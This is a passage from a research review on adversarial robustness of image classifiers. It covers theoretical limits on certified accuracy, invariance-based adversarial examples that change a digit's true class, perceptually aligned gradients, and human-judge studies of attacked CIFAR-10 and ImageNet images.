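Researchers without a perfect classifier therefore can't expect to have a perfect distance for testing the classifiers they do have. But a robustness test requires less than alignment does. It needs only a region around each photograph that contains no other class, whereas alignment requires every cat to be closer to every other cat than to any dog. An imperfect distance could still be adequate for the test if the radius is small enough, but the lemma does not establish how small.

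### Limits from overlapping classes

So far, each image has had at most one class. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, instead assume that some images could belong to more than one. Their example is a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. Even the best possible classifier sometimes mislabels such images, and its error rate is called the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun argue that robustness increases this error.

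In a simple example, each image is a single number, with cats spread evenly from 0 to 6 and an equal number of dogs spread evenly from 4 to 10. A third of all images fall between 4 and 6, where both labels are equally likely. The best classifier gets half of these wrong and is right 83% of the time overall. If the classifier switches from "cat" to "dog" at 5, an attacker who can move each number by 1 can cause an error on every image between 4 and 6. Accuracy then falls to 67%, and no other cutoff does better against this attack.

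To apply this to CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun need to know how much its classes overlap. They estimate this with kernel density estimation, which replaces each photograph with a smooth bump of probability and adds up the bumps. They then blur the result over the norm bound, since robustness requires each image to share its label with its neighbours. If q is the blurred distribution, their upper limit on robust accuracy is

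∫ max_k q(k | x) q(x) dx, taken over all x that are not too close to a boundary between classes.

The calculation treats images near a boundary as failures and assumes that the best classifier picks the most likely class for the others. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, this gives a limit of 67.49%. Zhang and Sun compare this limit with certified robust accuracy, the share of test images for which a computer can prove that no change within the bound alters a correct answer. The best certified result they cite rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, which is consistent with the limit.

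The limit depends heavily on the estimated overlap. If the calculation used only the photographs, the limit would be 100%, because the closest photographs from different classes are 54/255 apart and blurring them by 2/255 would create no overlap. Zhang and Sun reply that photography and compression lose information, and that human annotators gave uncertain labels to more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. Some overlap is therefore plausible, but its size is much harder to establish, because it depends on how wide the bumps are, and 50,000 photographs are very few for estimating a distribution over 3,072 values.

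The formula itself has a problem. It averages over the blurred images instead of the original ones, so it counts some images as if the attacker had moved them twice. Suppose that the cats run from 0 to 4 and the dogs from 6 to 10, and that the attacker can again move each number by 1. A cutoff at 5 then classifies practically every attacked image correctly, but the formula gives a limit of 93.75%.

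Morris, Murray and Stinson reach a milder conclusion for two classes in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026). They prove that a sufficiently flexible robust classifier stays close to the best ordinary one. The distance between them shrinks at least as fast as √ε, or as ε if the ordinary classifier is regular enough. In *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), Zhang and Sun themselves find a higher limit on robust accuracy when a model may give a different answer for a small share of each image's neighbours.

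Low certified scores may also be due to the training methods rather than the data. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that adversarially trained networks withstand attacks better than certified ones, but that software cannot prove their robustness in a reasonable time. De Palma uses them as teachers for networks that are easier to certify, and reports a significantly better balance between certified robustness and ordinary accuracy. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report further gains from a related method. If better training keeps raising the scores, the methods were at least partly responsible for the earlier low ones.

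The result hardest to reconcile with Zhang and Sun's limit is that Bartoldson and colleagues' best model keeps the original label on 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack at 8/255. The limit falls as the radius grows, so at 8/255 it should be below 67.49%. The two figures do not strictly contradict each other, because AutoAttack can overestimate robust accuracy. But for both to be right, AutoAttack would have to miss a successful perturbation on more than 6 of every 100 test images.

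## Robust models that keep the old label after people change theirs

A model can also reach high robust accuracy by keeping the original label on images that people would relabel. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) coined the name "invariance-based adversarial examples" for such images in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards, so that every set of internal values corresponds to exactly one image. Only 1,000 of those values decide the classifier's answer. They took these 1,000 values from one photograph and all the others from a second, then ran the network backwards. The picture it produced looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first.

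That network had ordinary training, and no norm limited the changes to the images. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out that the attack is trivial without a limit. If a model mistakes some untouched 3 for an 8, that 3 counts as an altered version of every 8 in the dataset. Finding such images is harder within the bound where a model is supposed to be reliable. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues first did this on MNIST in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), and the same five researchers presented an extension of that work in the 2020 paper.

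The 2019 paper starts with a classifier that rounds every pixel of an MNIST image to 0 (black) or 1 (white) before doing anything else. This loses almost no accuracy, because most MNIST pixels are already close to one of those values. Rounding also removes nearly any change smaller than 0.5, which makes the classifier very robust in the ℓ∞ norm. But an attacker can add grey strokes of brightness 0.45 to an image of a 1 until people see a 4. Rounding turns those strokes black again and restores the original 1, so the classifier's label doesn't change.

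### Turning one digit into another

The main attack does not consult a model at all. It looks for a small change that alters what people see, in four steps:

1. Take a test image and choose a digit to turn it into. The attack always pairs a 1, for example, with a 7 or a 4.
2. Take the training images of that digit and make many versions of each, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 of the 28 pixels, slanted by up to 20% and resized by up to 50%.
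3. Select the version t that is closest to the test image x.
4. Move every pixel of x towards the matching pixel of t, by at most ε.

For each pixel i, the last step amounts to

new xᵢ = xᵢ + clip( tᵢ − xᵢ to [−ε, ε] ).

The second step, alignment, matters because two digits drawn at different angles differ in many pixels that have nothing to do with their class. Aligning the digits makes their strokes overlap, so more of the permitted change goes into turning one digit into the other. Alignment takes minutes per image.

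Even with good alignment, the old digit does not disappear. At ε = 0.4, a black pixel where the new digit needs a stroke rises to 0.4, while a white pixel that the new digit doesn't need falls only to 0.6. The remains of the old digit are therefore brighter than the strokes added for the new one, which is probably one reason the attack often fails.

A second version of the attack limits how many pixels change (the ℓ0 norm) but not by how much. It marks the pixels that differ by more than 0.5 between the test image and the aligned image, and sorts them into clusters. It then tries every combination of clusters and uses an image-generating network to select the result that looks most like a real digit. In one example, the differences between an 8 and a 3 form three clusters, and changing one of them is enough to change the digit. Successful images had a median of 25 changed pixels out of 784.

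One of the researchers also altered 50 random test images by hand, in an image editor that enforced the bound.

### How often people changed their answer

Forty human judges each labelled 100 digits, half untouched and half altered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a label other than the original. The judges were unanimous on 98 of 100 untouched digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so unclear originals explain almost none of the label changes.

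| Attack | Share of images that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The automated figures are somewhat uncertain. The 2019 paper gives the result at 0.3 as 21% in a table but as 14 of 100 images in the text. The higher figure may come from a looser rule, the judges' most common answer, which the researchers used to select images for testing models.

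Either figure shows that another digit can lie within 0.3 of a test image. At 0.4, the gap between 37% and 88% shows how much the automated attack misses.

### What the models answered

Tramèr and colleagues then tested several models on the automatically generated images that people had relabelled and counted how often each model chose the new label. Binary-ABS, one of the robust models, rounds pixels to black or white.

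| Model | ℓ0 | ℓ∞ 0.3 | ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ bound 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 bound 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

All the robust models did worse than the undefended one. Binary-ABS had a published robust accuracy of 60% at 0.4, but it labelled only 8% of these images as the new digit. The models did worse at 0.3 than at 0.4 because the comparison includes only images that had changed people's answers, and a smaller change is less likely to alter a model's answer.

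However, these percentages come from few images. If people relabelled 21 images at 0.3, the undefended model's 33% is seven images. The undefended model in the 2019 paper got none of the ℓ∞ images right and scored 54% on the ℓ0 images, below two of the robust models. The evidence that robust models often miss the new digit is therefore stronger than the evidence that undefended models do much better.

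Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, independently tested newly trained networks on the handmade images. Their ordinary network agreed with people on 80.0% of those images. After adversarial training with a bound of 0.3, agreement fell to 57.9%, while accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 88.9%. Accuracy on clean digits fell only from 99.9% to 96.2%, so a test on clean digits would hardly have revealed the drop in agreement.

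### A correct proof and a wrong answer

In 2019, Huan Zhang and colleagues published a certified defence for MNIST. For at least 87% of the test images, they could prove that

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.4.

Tramèr and colleagues ran this model on all 100 automated images at 0.4, including those that had not changed people's answers. The model gave 96% of them their original label, and its labels matched people's on 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 handmade images, its labels matched people's on 12%, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

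These two figures follow almost directly from the human study. People relabelled 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones, so a model that never changed its answer could agree with them on only the remaining 63% and 12%. The certified model almost never changes its answer, as the proof implies it should.

The proof is correct, but it covers only the model f and the original label y, not the oracle O. The certified answer is therefore guaranteed to be right only where the label-preservation assumption holds, and is guaranteed to be wrong where the true class changes. If the handmade images are typical, 88% of test images have an image of a different digit within 0.4 of them. At least 75% of test images would then be both certified and this close to a different digit, and the model would be certain to mislabel an image near each of them.

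The same problem can arise with data other than images, such as graphs. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) studies models that classify the nodes of a graph, and defines "over-robustness" as robustness beyond the point at which the meaning of the data changes. It uses a reference classifier instead of human judges to determine where that point is.

### The effect of the training radius

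A smaller bound reduces the problem but does not remove it. Tramèr and colleagues adversarially trained networks with the same architecture using ℓ∞ bounds from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger bounds agreed with people less often on the relabelled images. Even networks trained with bounds below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

The harm also extends to larger perturbations than the protection does. A network trained at 0.2 kept the original label on only 6% of test images under a PGD attack of size 0.3, and on none at 0.4. Yet at both sizes it was still worse than an undefended network at recognising the new digits.

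### Overly-robust features

A network can learn to ignore changes that turn one digit into another and still label clean digits well. Tramèr and colleagues explain this by how people prepare datasets. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. Even an infinite supply of digits prepared this way might never include the altered images, so a network could mislabel those images without losing accuracy on the prepared digits.

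The network also needs to rely on a property that survives large changes. The researchers call this an overly-robust feature, meaning one that predicts the label within the dataset and is hard to alter but does not determine how people classify the image. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This number is presumably a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8 in general, but in MNIST it is a fairly good predictor, and it withstands noise of size 0.4.

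They make the argument precise with an artificial task. Each input is a list of d + 2 numbers, produced from a hidden value z that is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

x₁ = z/2

x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise

x₃, …, x_{d+2} = random draws from a normal distribution with mean z/√d and variance k

The true class is the sign of x₁. In the real world, k is large and x₂ is almost useless for predicting the class. With k = 100, it matches the class 50.5% of the time. Tidying the data removes unusual cases, which the model represents by lowering k to 1 + α, where α is small. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the class about 95% of the time. The dataset also has a small share of wrong labels, which can be ignored here.

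Now suppose an attacker may change each number by up to 0.99. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ has a robust accuracy of about 95%, because x₂ is either 1 or −1 and a change of 0.99 can't reverse its sign. But x₁ is only 0.5 from zero. If x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, the attacker can subtract 0.6 from x₁, which changes the true class but not the classifier's answer. Under the worst such changes, the classifier never agrees with the oracle. A classifier that uses x₁ would always be right, yet the usual scoring would give it a robust accuracy of 0%, because the attacker can always change its answer.

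The paper also claims that the most accurate classifier on this dataset would be too sensitive, because it would use the many weak features x₃, …, x_{d+2}, which tiny changes can reverse together. But in the task as defined, x₁ alone reveals the true class and the label errors are random, so the most accurate classifier would ignore the other features. A footnote suggests making x₁ hard to learn, which could repair this claim. The argument about x₂ does not depend on the claim.

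The artificial task suggests randomising the features that should not matter. If x₂ varied at random during training, no classifier could rely on it. For MNIST, the researchers trained networks on digits that they had rotated and shifted slightly before adding the adversarial noise. This made high robust accuracy at large bounds harder to reach, as expected if some of the attacked images really show another digit. The networks' outputs also matched people's labels more often on the relabelled images. The remedy is only partial, however, because the networks trained this way with large bounds still did worse than an undefended network.

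### From digits to photographs

Bounds of 0.3 and 0.4 are roughly ten to thirteen times the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which models could withstand such large changes. They expected the same trade-off on other datasets once models there became equally robust, but their result does not show that the trade-off already exists at 8/255.

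They searched for images that people would relabel, so their results show that such images exist within the bound, but not how often a standard attack would produce one. But the search ignored the models' weaknesses, and an attacker who exploited those weaknesses might cause more errors than these experiments found.

The closest parallels on photographs use much larger changes. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) move one photograph step by step towards another. At each step they remove the part of the movement that would alter the network's confidence, and add a small correction to keep the confidence high. A goose becomes a Scottish terrier while the network still classifies it as a goose. The method works on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although faint traces of the first photograph sometimes remain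 with the latter. The final image is nearly a copy of the second photograph, so the total change far exceeds any usual bound.

Borji tested five people in 2026 on CIFAR-10 images altered so that a network would keep its answer. At an ℓ2 norm of 16, people chose the right class only 8% of the time and "cannot tell" 83% of the time. These images are mostly ambiguous, so they do not show a model missing a new class. In a separate test, the attack succeeded every time against both an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, so the test cannot show whether robust training made things worse. At norms of 1 and 2.5, people recognised 88% of the images, compared with 85% of the clean ones. An 8/255 change has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.74, so changes of about that size did not noticeably reduce recognition here, though each figure comes from fewer than 20 answers.

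Other evidence conflicts with the MNIST trend. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and changed it until a network was at least 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. They estimated that the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 independent directions for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 250 for the most robust networks, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. By this measure, robust networks accept a much narrower range of images. Part of the difference may come from the 90% threshold, since robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident even on photographs that they label correctly. The measure also covers all possible images, whereas the MNIST experiments cover only images close to real ones.

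Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared people and robust models on altered ImageNet photographs. The changes had to be about twice as large for people to abandon the original class as often as the models did, so the models were still too sensitive on these photographs. However, the researchers had designed the changes to alter a robust model's answer, which made them unlikely to find images on which people change their answer first.

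No one seems to have directly repeated the MNIST experiment on photographs yet, with human relabelling at 8/255. The deceptive images that Bartoldson and colleagues found could be a starting point. The attacked model changed its answer on those images too, but if another robust model still gave one of them its original label, that image would be an invariance-based adversarial example for the second model at the standard bound.

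## Why attacks on robust models can make images look like another class

PGD and AutoAttack alter an image to change a model's prediction, without measuring how people see the image. Whether it also looks different to people depends on which features the model relies on. An ordinary network responds to many faint patterns that mean nothing to people, and an attacker can fool it by altering only those. Adversarial training makes a network much less sensitive to such patterns, so the attacker has to change edges, textures and colours that people also use.

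### Weak and strong clues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task that shows the difference. Each input is a list of numbers and belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1. The first number equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other d numbers are random draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

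With d = 3,600 and η = 0.05, the sign of any one of these weak clues matches the class only 52% of the time, but the sign of their average matches it 99.9% of the time. Training for accuracy therefore favours the average. An attacker who shifts every weak clue by 0.1 against the true class reverses the average, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the first number is right 95% of the time. To fool it, the attacker has to push that number past zero, which takes a change of at least 1, ten times the shift that reverses the average.

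Addepalli and colleagues apply this task to the question of labels. They treat the first number as something people notice and the weak clues as things people ignore. An attack on the ordinary classifier then leaves the true label alone, while a successful attack on the robust one changes it. (The perturbation they write down for the robust case is 2η, which is too small to reverse the first number.)

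The conclusion assumes that the only robust clue is the one humans use. A real network could also rely on overly robust features, such as the number of bright pixels in a digit, and an attacker could then fool it without changing the image's true class.

### Perceptually aligned gradients

Tsipras and colleagues made pictures of the gradients that PGD follows, only scaling and clipping the values. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks lined up with edges and other visible parts of the object. Researchers call the second kind perceptually aligned gradients.

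PGD under an ℓ∞ bound uses only the signs of the gradient, so its visible effect depends on how those signs are arranged. Suppose an attacker changes each pixel in a 16-pixel patch by 8 brightness levels. The patch's average brightness typically moves by only 2 levels if the signs are random, but it moves by 8 if they are all the same, and a viewer may then see a darker ear or a longer snout. Addepalli and colleagues describe the perturbations from their robust models as smooth, and say the most salient property of these perturbations is that they match the image spatially.

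*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a partial explanation by proving that, for two normally distributed classes, adversarial training under an ℓ2 bound can turn the gradient towards the line that joins the class means.

For example, suppose two classes differ by 2 in the brightness of a large patch and by 0.2 in a faint texture. Within each class, the brightness has a variance of 1 and the texture has a variance of 0.01. The most accurate linear classifier weights each feature by its difference divided by its variance, so the texture gets ten times the weight of the patch, and an attacker would mostly change the texture. As the training bound grows, the weights move towards the differences alone, which would give the patch ten times the weight of the texture. Following the gradient then moves an image towards the other class.

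Tsipras and colleagues saw this happen in photographs. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with a bound of 4/255 and then attacked it with a bound of 0.125, about 32/255. The results "can often be perceived as samples from that class", meaning the class that the attack had moved them towards. The same attack on an ordinary network gave noisy versions of the original. The researchers also blended each original with its attacked version:

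x + tδ, with t rising from 0 to 1.

The blends changed smoothly from one class to the other. At t = 1/4, no pixel value has changed by more than 8/255, so the standard bound covers about the first quarter of this path. Tsipras and colleagues wrote that full-size changes could truly alter the class, but they relied on their own inspection of the images.

Perturbations from ordinary networks contain some meaningful structure, but noise specific to each network hides it. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 200 ImageNet photographs using 270 networks, with ten slightly noisy copies of each photograph per network, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph. Given only the averaged perturbation and a list of 20 classes, people named the original object 80.7% of the time, against 5% by guessing.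 The pattern was usually a faint negative of the object, which lowers the object's contrast when added to the photograph. When the researchers gave perturbations from a single network to an image classifier, rather than to people, it did no better than chance.

Feng, Linsley and colleagues found in *Beyond Adversarial Robustness* that as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, attackers needed larger changes to fool them, but those changes matched less and less well with the parts of the image that people use. Adversarial training improved the match.

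### Low-contrast images change first

Addepalli and colleagues found that attacks on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network left an image's original class recognisable even at large bounds. Attacks on an adversarially trained network began to change the apparent class at 16/255, where a frog partly resembled a deer, and often changed it completely at 32/255. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, mostly preserved the class even against a robust network. The effect therefore requires both a robust model and an attack that follows its gradients.

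The bound at which an image changes class also depends on the image's contrast. Addepalli and colleagues measured contrast as the variance in intensity among the 20% of pixels that deviate most from the average. Low-contrast photographs appeared to change class at bounds where high-contrast ones did not.

This may be because a small change in brightness can mostly remove or even reverse a faint edge, but not a strong one. With a bound of 8/255, an attacker can turn neighbouring regions of brightness 120 and 140 into 128 and 132, which removes most of the edge between them. Regions of 100 and 108 can swap values, which reverses the edge. But regions of 50 and 200 can get no closer than 58 and 192, so the edge remains obvious. Elsayed and colleagues informally noticed similar effects in their own attacked photographs: weakened edges, new texture boundaries, and changes in dark areas, where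 a small change in brightness is easier to see.

The researchers assessed the effect of contrast by inspecting the images themselves, without independent judges. They also made the images for smaller bounds by clipping an attack designed for the largest one, which may understate what an attack designed for a small bound can do. Still, the finding implies that a single ε is a stricter limit for some photographs than for others. For SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers with many low-contrast images, Addepalli and colleagues set the limit for invisible changes at 4/255 instead of 8/255.

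### Experiments with people

Three research groups measured how attacked photographs affect people's choices. All three used larger images than CIFAR-10's, and most of their perturbations were also larger.

Elsayed and colleagues added a layer that imitates the blur of the human eye to each of ten ordinary ImageNet networks, then attacked all ten at once. Besides the brief-viewing test on cats, dogs and other pairs, they ran one in which both answer choices were wrong. For instance, they altered an image of an airplane so that the networks would classify it as a dog, flashed it on a screen and asked people whether it was a cat or a dog. People chose the attacker's class significantly more than half the time. A general loss of image quality would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

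Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, appear to report the same brief-viewing experiment, since the numbers of participants match. They estimate that the attack raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the same perturbation upside down. With no time limit, the error rate for cats and dogs was 13.5% under attack and 8.9% in the control condition. They accept that the noise may have worked partly by covering important details.

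Their later experiments avoid both brief viewing and very large changes. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph for as long as they liked and chose, for example, the more cat-like one. In one experiment, the attack pushed one version towards "cat", and the other version carried the mirror image of the same perturbation. The bounds ranged from 2/255 to 16/255. Across three experiments with almost 400 people each, participants chose the version that the networks scored higher for the class in question about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and this bias grew with the bound.

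This shows that people are sensitive to perturbations near the standard size, but not that the images were invalid. A participant can find one picture of an elephant slightly more cat-like than another and still see an elephant in both.

Gaziv and colleagues found much larger effects by attacking robust networks. They showed each picture for 200 milliseconds to online participants, who chose among nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. With an ℓ2 limit of 30, attacks on a robust network led people to choose a different category from the original about 90% of the time. Attacks on an ordinary network had almost no effect at the same limit. Varying the display time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

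The 90% figure doesn't show whether the images were deceptive or just ambiguous, because people who recognised nothing and guessed among nine categories would miss the original 89% of the time. In a more informative second experiment, the researchers steered images towards a chosen category, and people picked that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Many of those images must have looked like the new class.

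Some caution is still necessary, because participants could not answer "none of these". *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people's agreement with ordinary networks on several kinds of adversarial image fell to near chance once researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers. Participants had apparently been making educated guesses from features such as colour. Such guessing is less likely to explain Gaziv and colleagues' result, because their participants had the same answer options for images made by attacking ordinary networks, and those attacks had no effect on their answers.

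| Study | Models attacked | Viewing time | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten ordinary networks | About 63–71 ms | ℓ∞ of 32/255, or 40/255 when neither answer was right |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, paired images | Neural networks | Unlimited | ℓ∞ of 2/255 to 16/255 |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Robust and ordinary networks | 200 ms | ℓ2 up to 30 for the results above |

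Gaziv and colleagues used an ℓ2 limit of 30 on images with 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. Spread evenly, a change of 30 moves each value by about 20/255. The standard 8/255 bound would allow a maximum ℓ2 norm of about 12 on these images, compared with 1.74 on CIFAR-10's smaller ones, so their largest effects came from changes roughly two and a half times the standard size. An ℓ2 limit also lets the attacker concentrate the change on the object, which an ℓ∞ bound restricts.

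Gaziv and colleagues found that networks trained with an ℓ∞ bound, like those on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, were significantly less effective at changing what people saw. But a CIFAR-10 picture has a forty-ninth as many pixels as the images in their study, and people may lose track of a small, blurry object more easily. The 90% figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

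### Whether a stronger model explains the disagreement over 8/255

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid images at 8/255, a bound at which Addepalli and colleagues had expected the original label to still fit every image. The two groups attacked models that differed greatly in robustness. Under AutoAttack, Addepalli and colleagues' networks still predicted the original label for 51% to 58% of test images, while Bartoldson and colleagues' best model did so for 73.71%.

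Salvatore and colleagues provide some evidence that following the gradients of a more robust network produces recognisable animals more often. They altered random noise until a network was confident that it belonged to a class. None of the images they display for a network with 43% robust accuracy was recognisable. The dog and the horse were recognisable at 60% robust accuracy, and the deer was too at 71%. However, this worked for only a few classes, and they set no limit on the size of the change.

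Gaziv and colleagues found that more robust training did not always help. Networks trained with an ℓ2 bound of 3 produced stronger effects on people than networks trained with a bound of 1, but raising the bound to 10 made the perturbations less effective for their size. Attacks on ordinary networks can also make an image look more like another class. Elsayed and colleagues used one at 8/255 to make a cat look slightly more dog-like, although the cat had resembled a dog from the start.

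A more robust model also makes fewer errors under attack, so invalid images can make up a larger share of them. If attacks on two models, one with 51% robust accuracy and one with 74%, made the same 5 images in every 100 invalid, those images would be about 10% of the first model's errors and 19% of the second's. Invalid images would then be easier to find among the second model's errors, even though the attacks on it produced no more of them.

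The two groups also looked for invalid images differently, with Addepalli and colleagues inspecting examples and Bartoldson and colleagues asking judges to label them. Model strength probably explains part of the disagreement, but a fair test would attack the same photographs using a weak and a strong model and show both versions to the same judges.

### Exponential misalignment

Even the strongest networks still differ from people in important ways. Salvatore and colleagues explain this by the size of the region of image space that a network confidently assigns to each class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this region extends in nearly every direction. Volume typically grows exponentially with the number of directions, so the "cat" region contains vastly more images than people would call cats. They call this exponential misalignment and argue that it causes adversarial examples, because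 a region that nearly fills the space passes close to every photograph of a dog.

They support the argument with a simplified model in which the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions and a random centre, inside a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the region is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. The first term counts the directions in which the region has no width. Each adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. For D = 3,072, this term is about 510 when d = 10, as for real photographs of one class, and only 2 when d = 3,060, as for an ordinary network's region.

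Among 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have regions with fewer dimensions, and random images lay further from those regions. This fits the hypothesis, but a correlation doesn't show that reducing the dimensions would make a network robust. Adversarial training pushes other classes away from each photograph, which could itself shrink the regions.

Even the most robust networks confidently assign each class a region of images with far more dimensions than the set of real photographs of that class. The region therefore includes many images in which people would not see the object. An attacker may be able to use some of the extra dimensions to fool a robust network without making the image look like another class to people.

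### How far a robust model's error predicts a human one

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested robust models on images designed to make them disagree. They took four robust ImageNet networks, two at a time, and assigned each network in the pair a different class, such as "lion" and "race car". They then used a search to adjust the inputs of an image-generating network until each classifier favoured its assigned class. Sixty people chose between the two classes for the resulting 1,008 images, with ten people judging each image and no time limit.

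Each model matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another model. The majority vote of the other participants predicted those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The models did no better on images that all ten people classified the same way.

The average is near chance partly because of the design. The two models being compared always give different labels, so whenever one matches a person's choice, the other does not, and the four models together had to average about 50%. Individual models could still have scored higher or lower. A model that classified images as people do would have scored about 86%, and the models compared with it would have scored less, but none of the four had such an advantage.

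Seventeen other robust models provide a less adversarial comparison because the researchers had not used them to create the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The researchers found no significant link between these models' robust accuracy and their agreement with people.

Reznik and colleagues point out that these images lie far outside any norm bound around a photograph. Adversarial training directly controls a model's answers only inside such bounds, so their result doesn't contradict Gaziv and colleagues'. A robust model can share enough visual cues with people for its gradients to lead towards a recognisable dog, but still place the boundary between "dog" and "cat" somewhere different from where people do.

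A robust model's error on an attacked photograph is thus a much better sign that people will also misclassify it than an ordinary model's error is. If the class has changed, the robust model's new label is a reasonable guess at what people will see. But in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, it typically took about twice as large a change to fool people as to fool the model, so a perturbation just large enough to fool the model may leave the picture recognisable to most people.

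A robust model's prediction should become more reliable as the change to the image grows. Addepalli and colleagues use this in their training method, which takes a robust model's prediction on heavily attacked images, at 24/255 on CIFAR-10, in place of a human label. At 8/255, the same substitution would count many valid images as invalid.

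## How human judges, vision models and perceptual metrics detect invalid images

At 8/255, a robust model's answer is only a rough guide to what people see, so the most direct way to count the invalid images in a standard test is to have people label the attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues did this for their best CIFAR-10 model, which kept the original label on 7,371 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. They asked human judges what the attacked and clean versions of the other 2,629 showed.

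### The CIFAR-10 study

Three members of the research team each labelled 5,258 pictures, made up of the attacked and clean versions of every image, at their own pace over several days. A web page showed the attacked version first and the clean version after they had labelled the attacked one. They could see a running score after each pair.

The fourth judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, labelled only the attacked pictures. The researchers told it that each picture contained one of the ten classes.

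The researchers counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four judges, or one person with high confidence, gave the original label. This made 1,902 pictures valid and 727 invalid. About 284 of the invalid pictures (39%) were deceptive, meaning that most of the people chose the same wrong label as the attacked model. The other 443 or so were ambiguous.

Chance agreement can't explain most of the deceptive pictures. If the three people and the model had all guessed at random among the six animal classes, two or more of the people would have picked the model's wrong label on about 8% of the invalid pictures, or 60 of them. But guesses aren't random. A brown, four-legged blur may suggest "deer" to both people and the model, even if nobody clearly sees a deer. The test for deceptive pictures doesn't use the confidence ratings, so it can't distinguish a shared guess from a clear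 view of the wrong animal.

### Invalid images and human errors

The study produced three figures that are easy to confuse.

| | Number of images | Share of the 2,629 | Share of the whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid images | 727 | 27.7% | 7.3% |
| Average errors per person | 954 | 36.3% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4's errors | 1,469 | 55.9% | 14.7% |

The last column assumes that people and GPT-4 would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly. On that assumption, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate an average human accuracy of 90.46% on the whole test set, or 9,046 correct answers. Subtracting the 7,371 leaves 1,675 correct answers on the 2,629 images that the judges saw, or about 64%. GPT-4 labelled 1,160 of those 2,629 images correctly, or 44%.

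The average person made more errors than there are invalid images because an image can be valid even if one or two people mislabel it. The paper also estimates human accuracy without the invalid images. Together, the two estimates show that people gave the original label to about 1,574 of the 1,902 valid images (83%) and about 101 of the 727 invalid ones (14%).

We can use the 14% to work out how much the count depends on the rule. An invalid picture can have at most one correct answer, because two would have made it valid. The three people's roughly 300 correct answers on invalid pictures must therefore each be on a different picture. On each of these pictures, one person chose the original label with low confidence and the other two were wrong. Random guessing among the six animals would produce about 240 such pictures, so some of the 300 probably kept a trace of the original object.

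The three people made about 984 errors in total on the valid pictures. A picture fails a simple majority vote if at least two of them get it wrong, so at most about 492 valid pictures could fail.

| Rule for calling a picture valid | Invalid pictures |
|---|---|
| At least one of the three people is right | About 420 |
| The study's rule | 727 |
| At least two of the three people are right | 727 to about 1,220 |

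With the same human answers, the share of invalid images in the test set could be from 4% to 12%.

### Errors that were there before the attack

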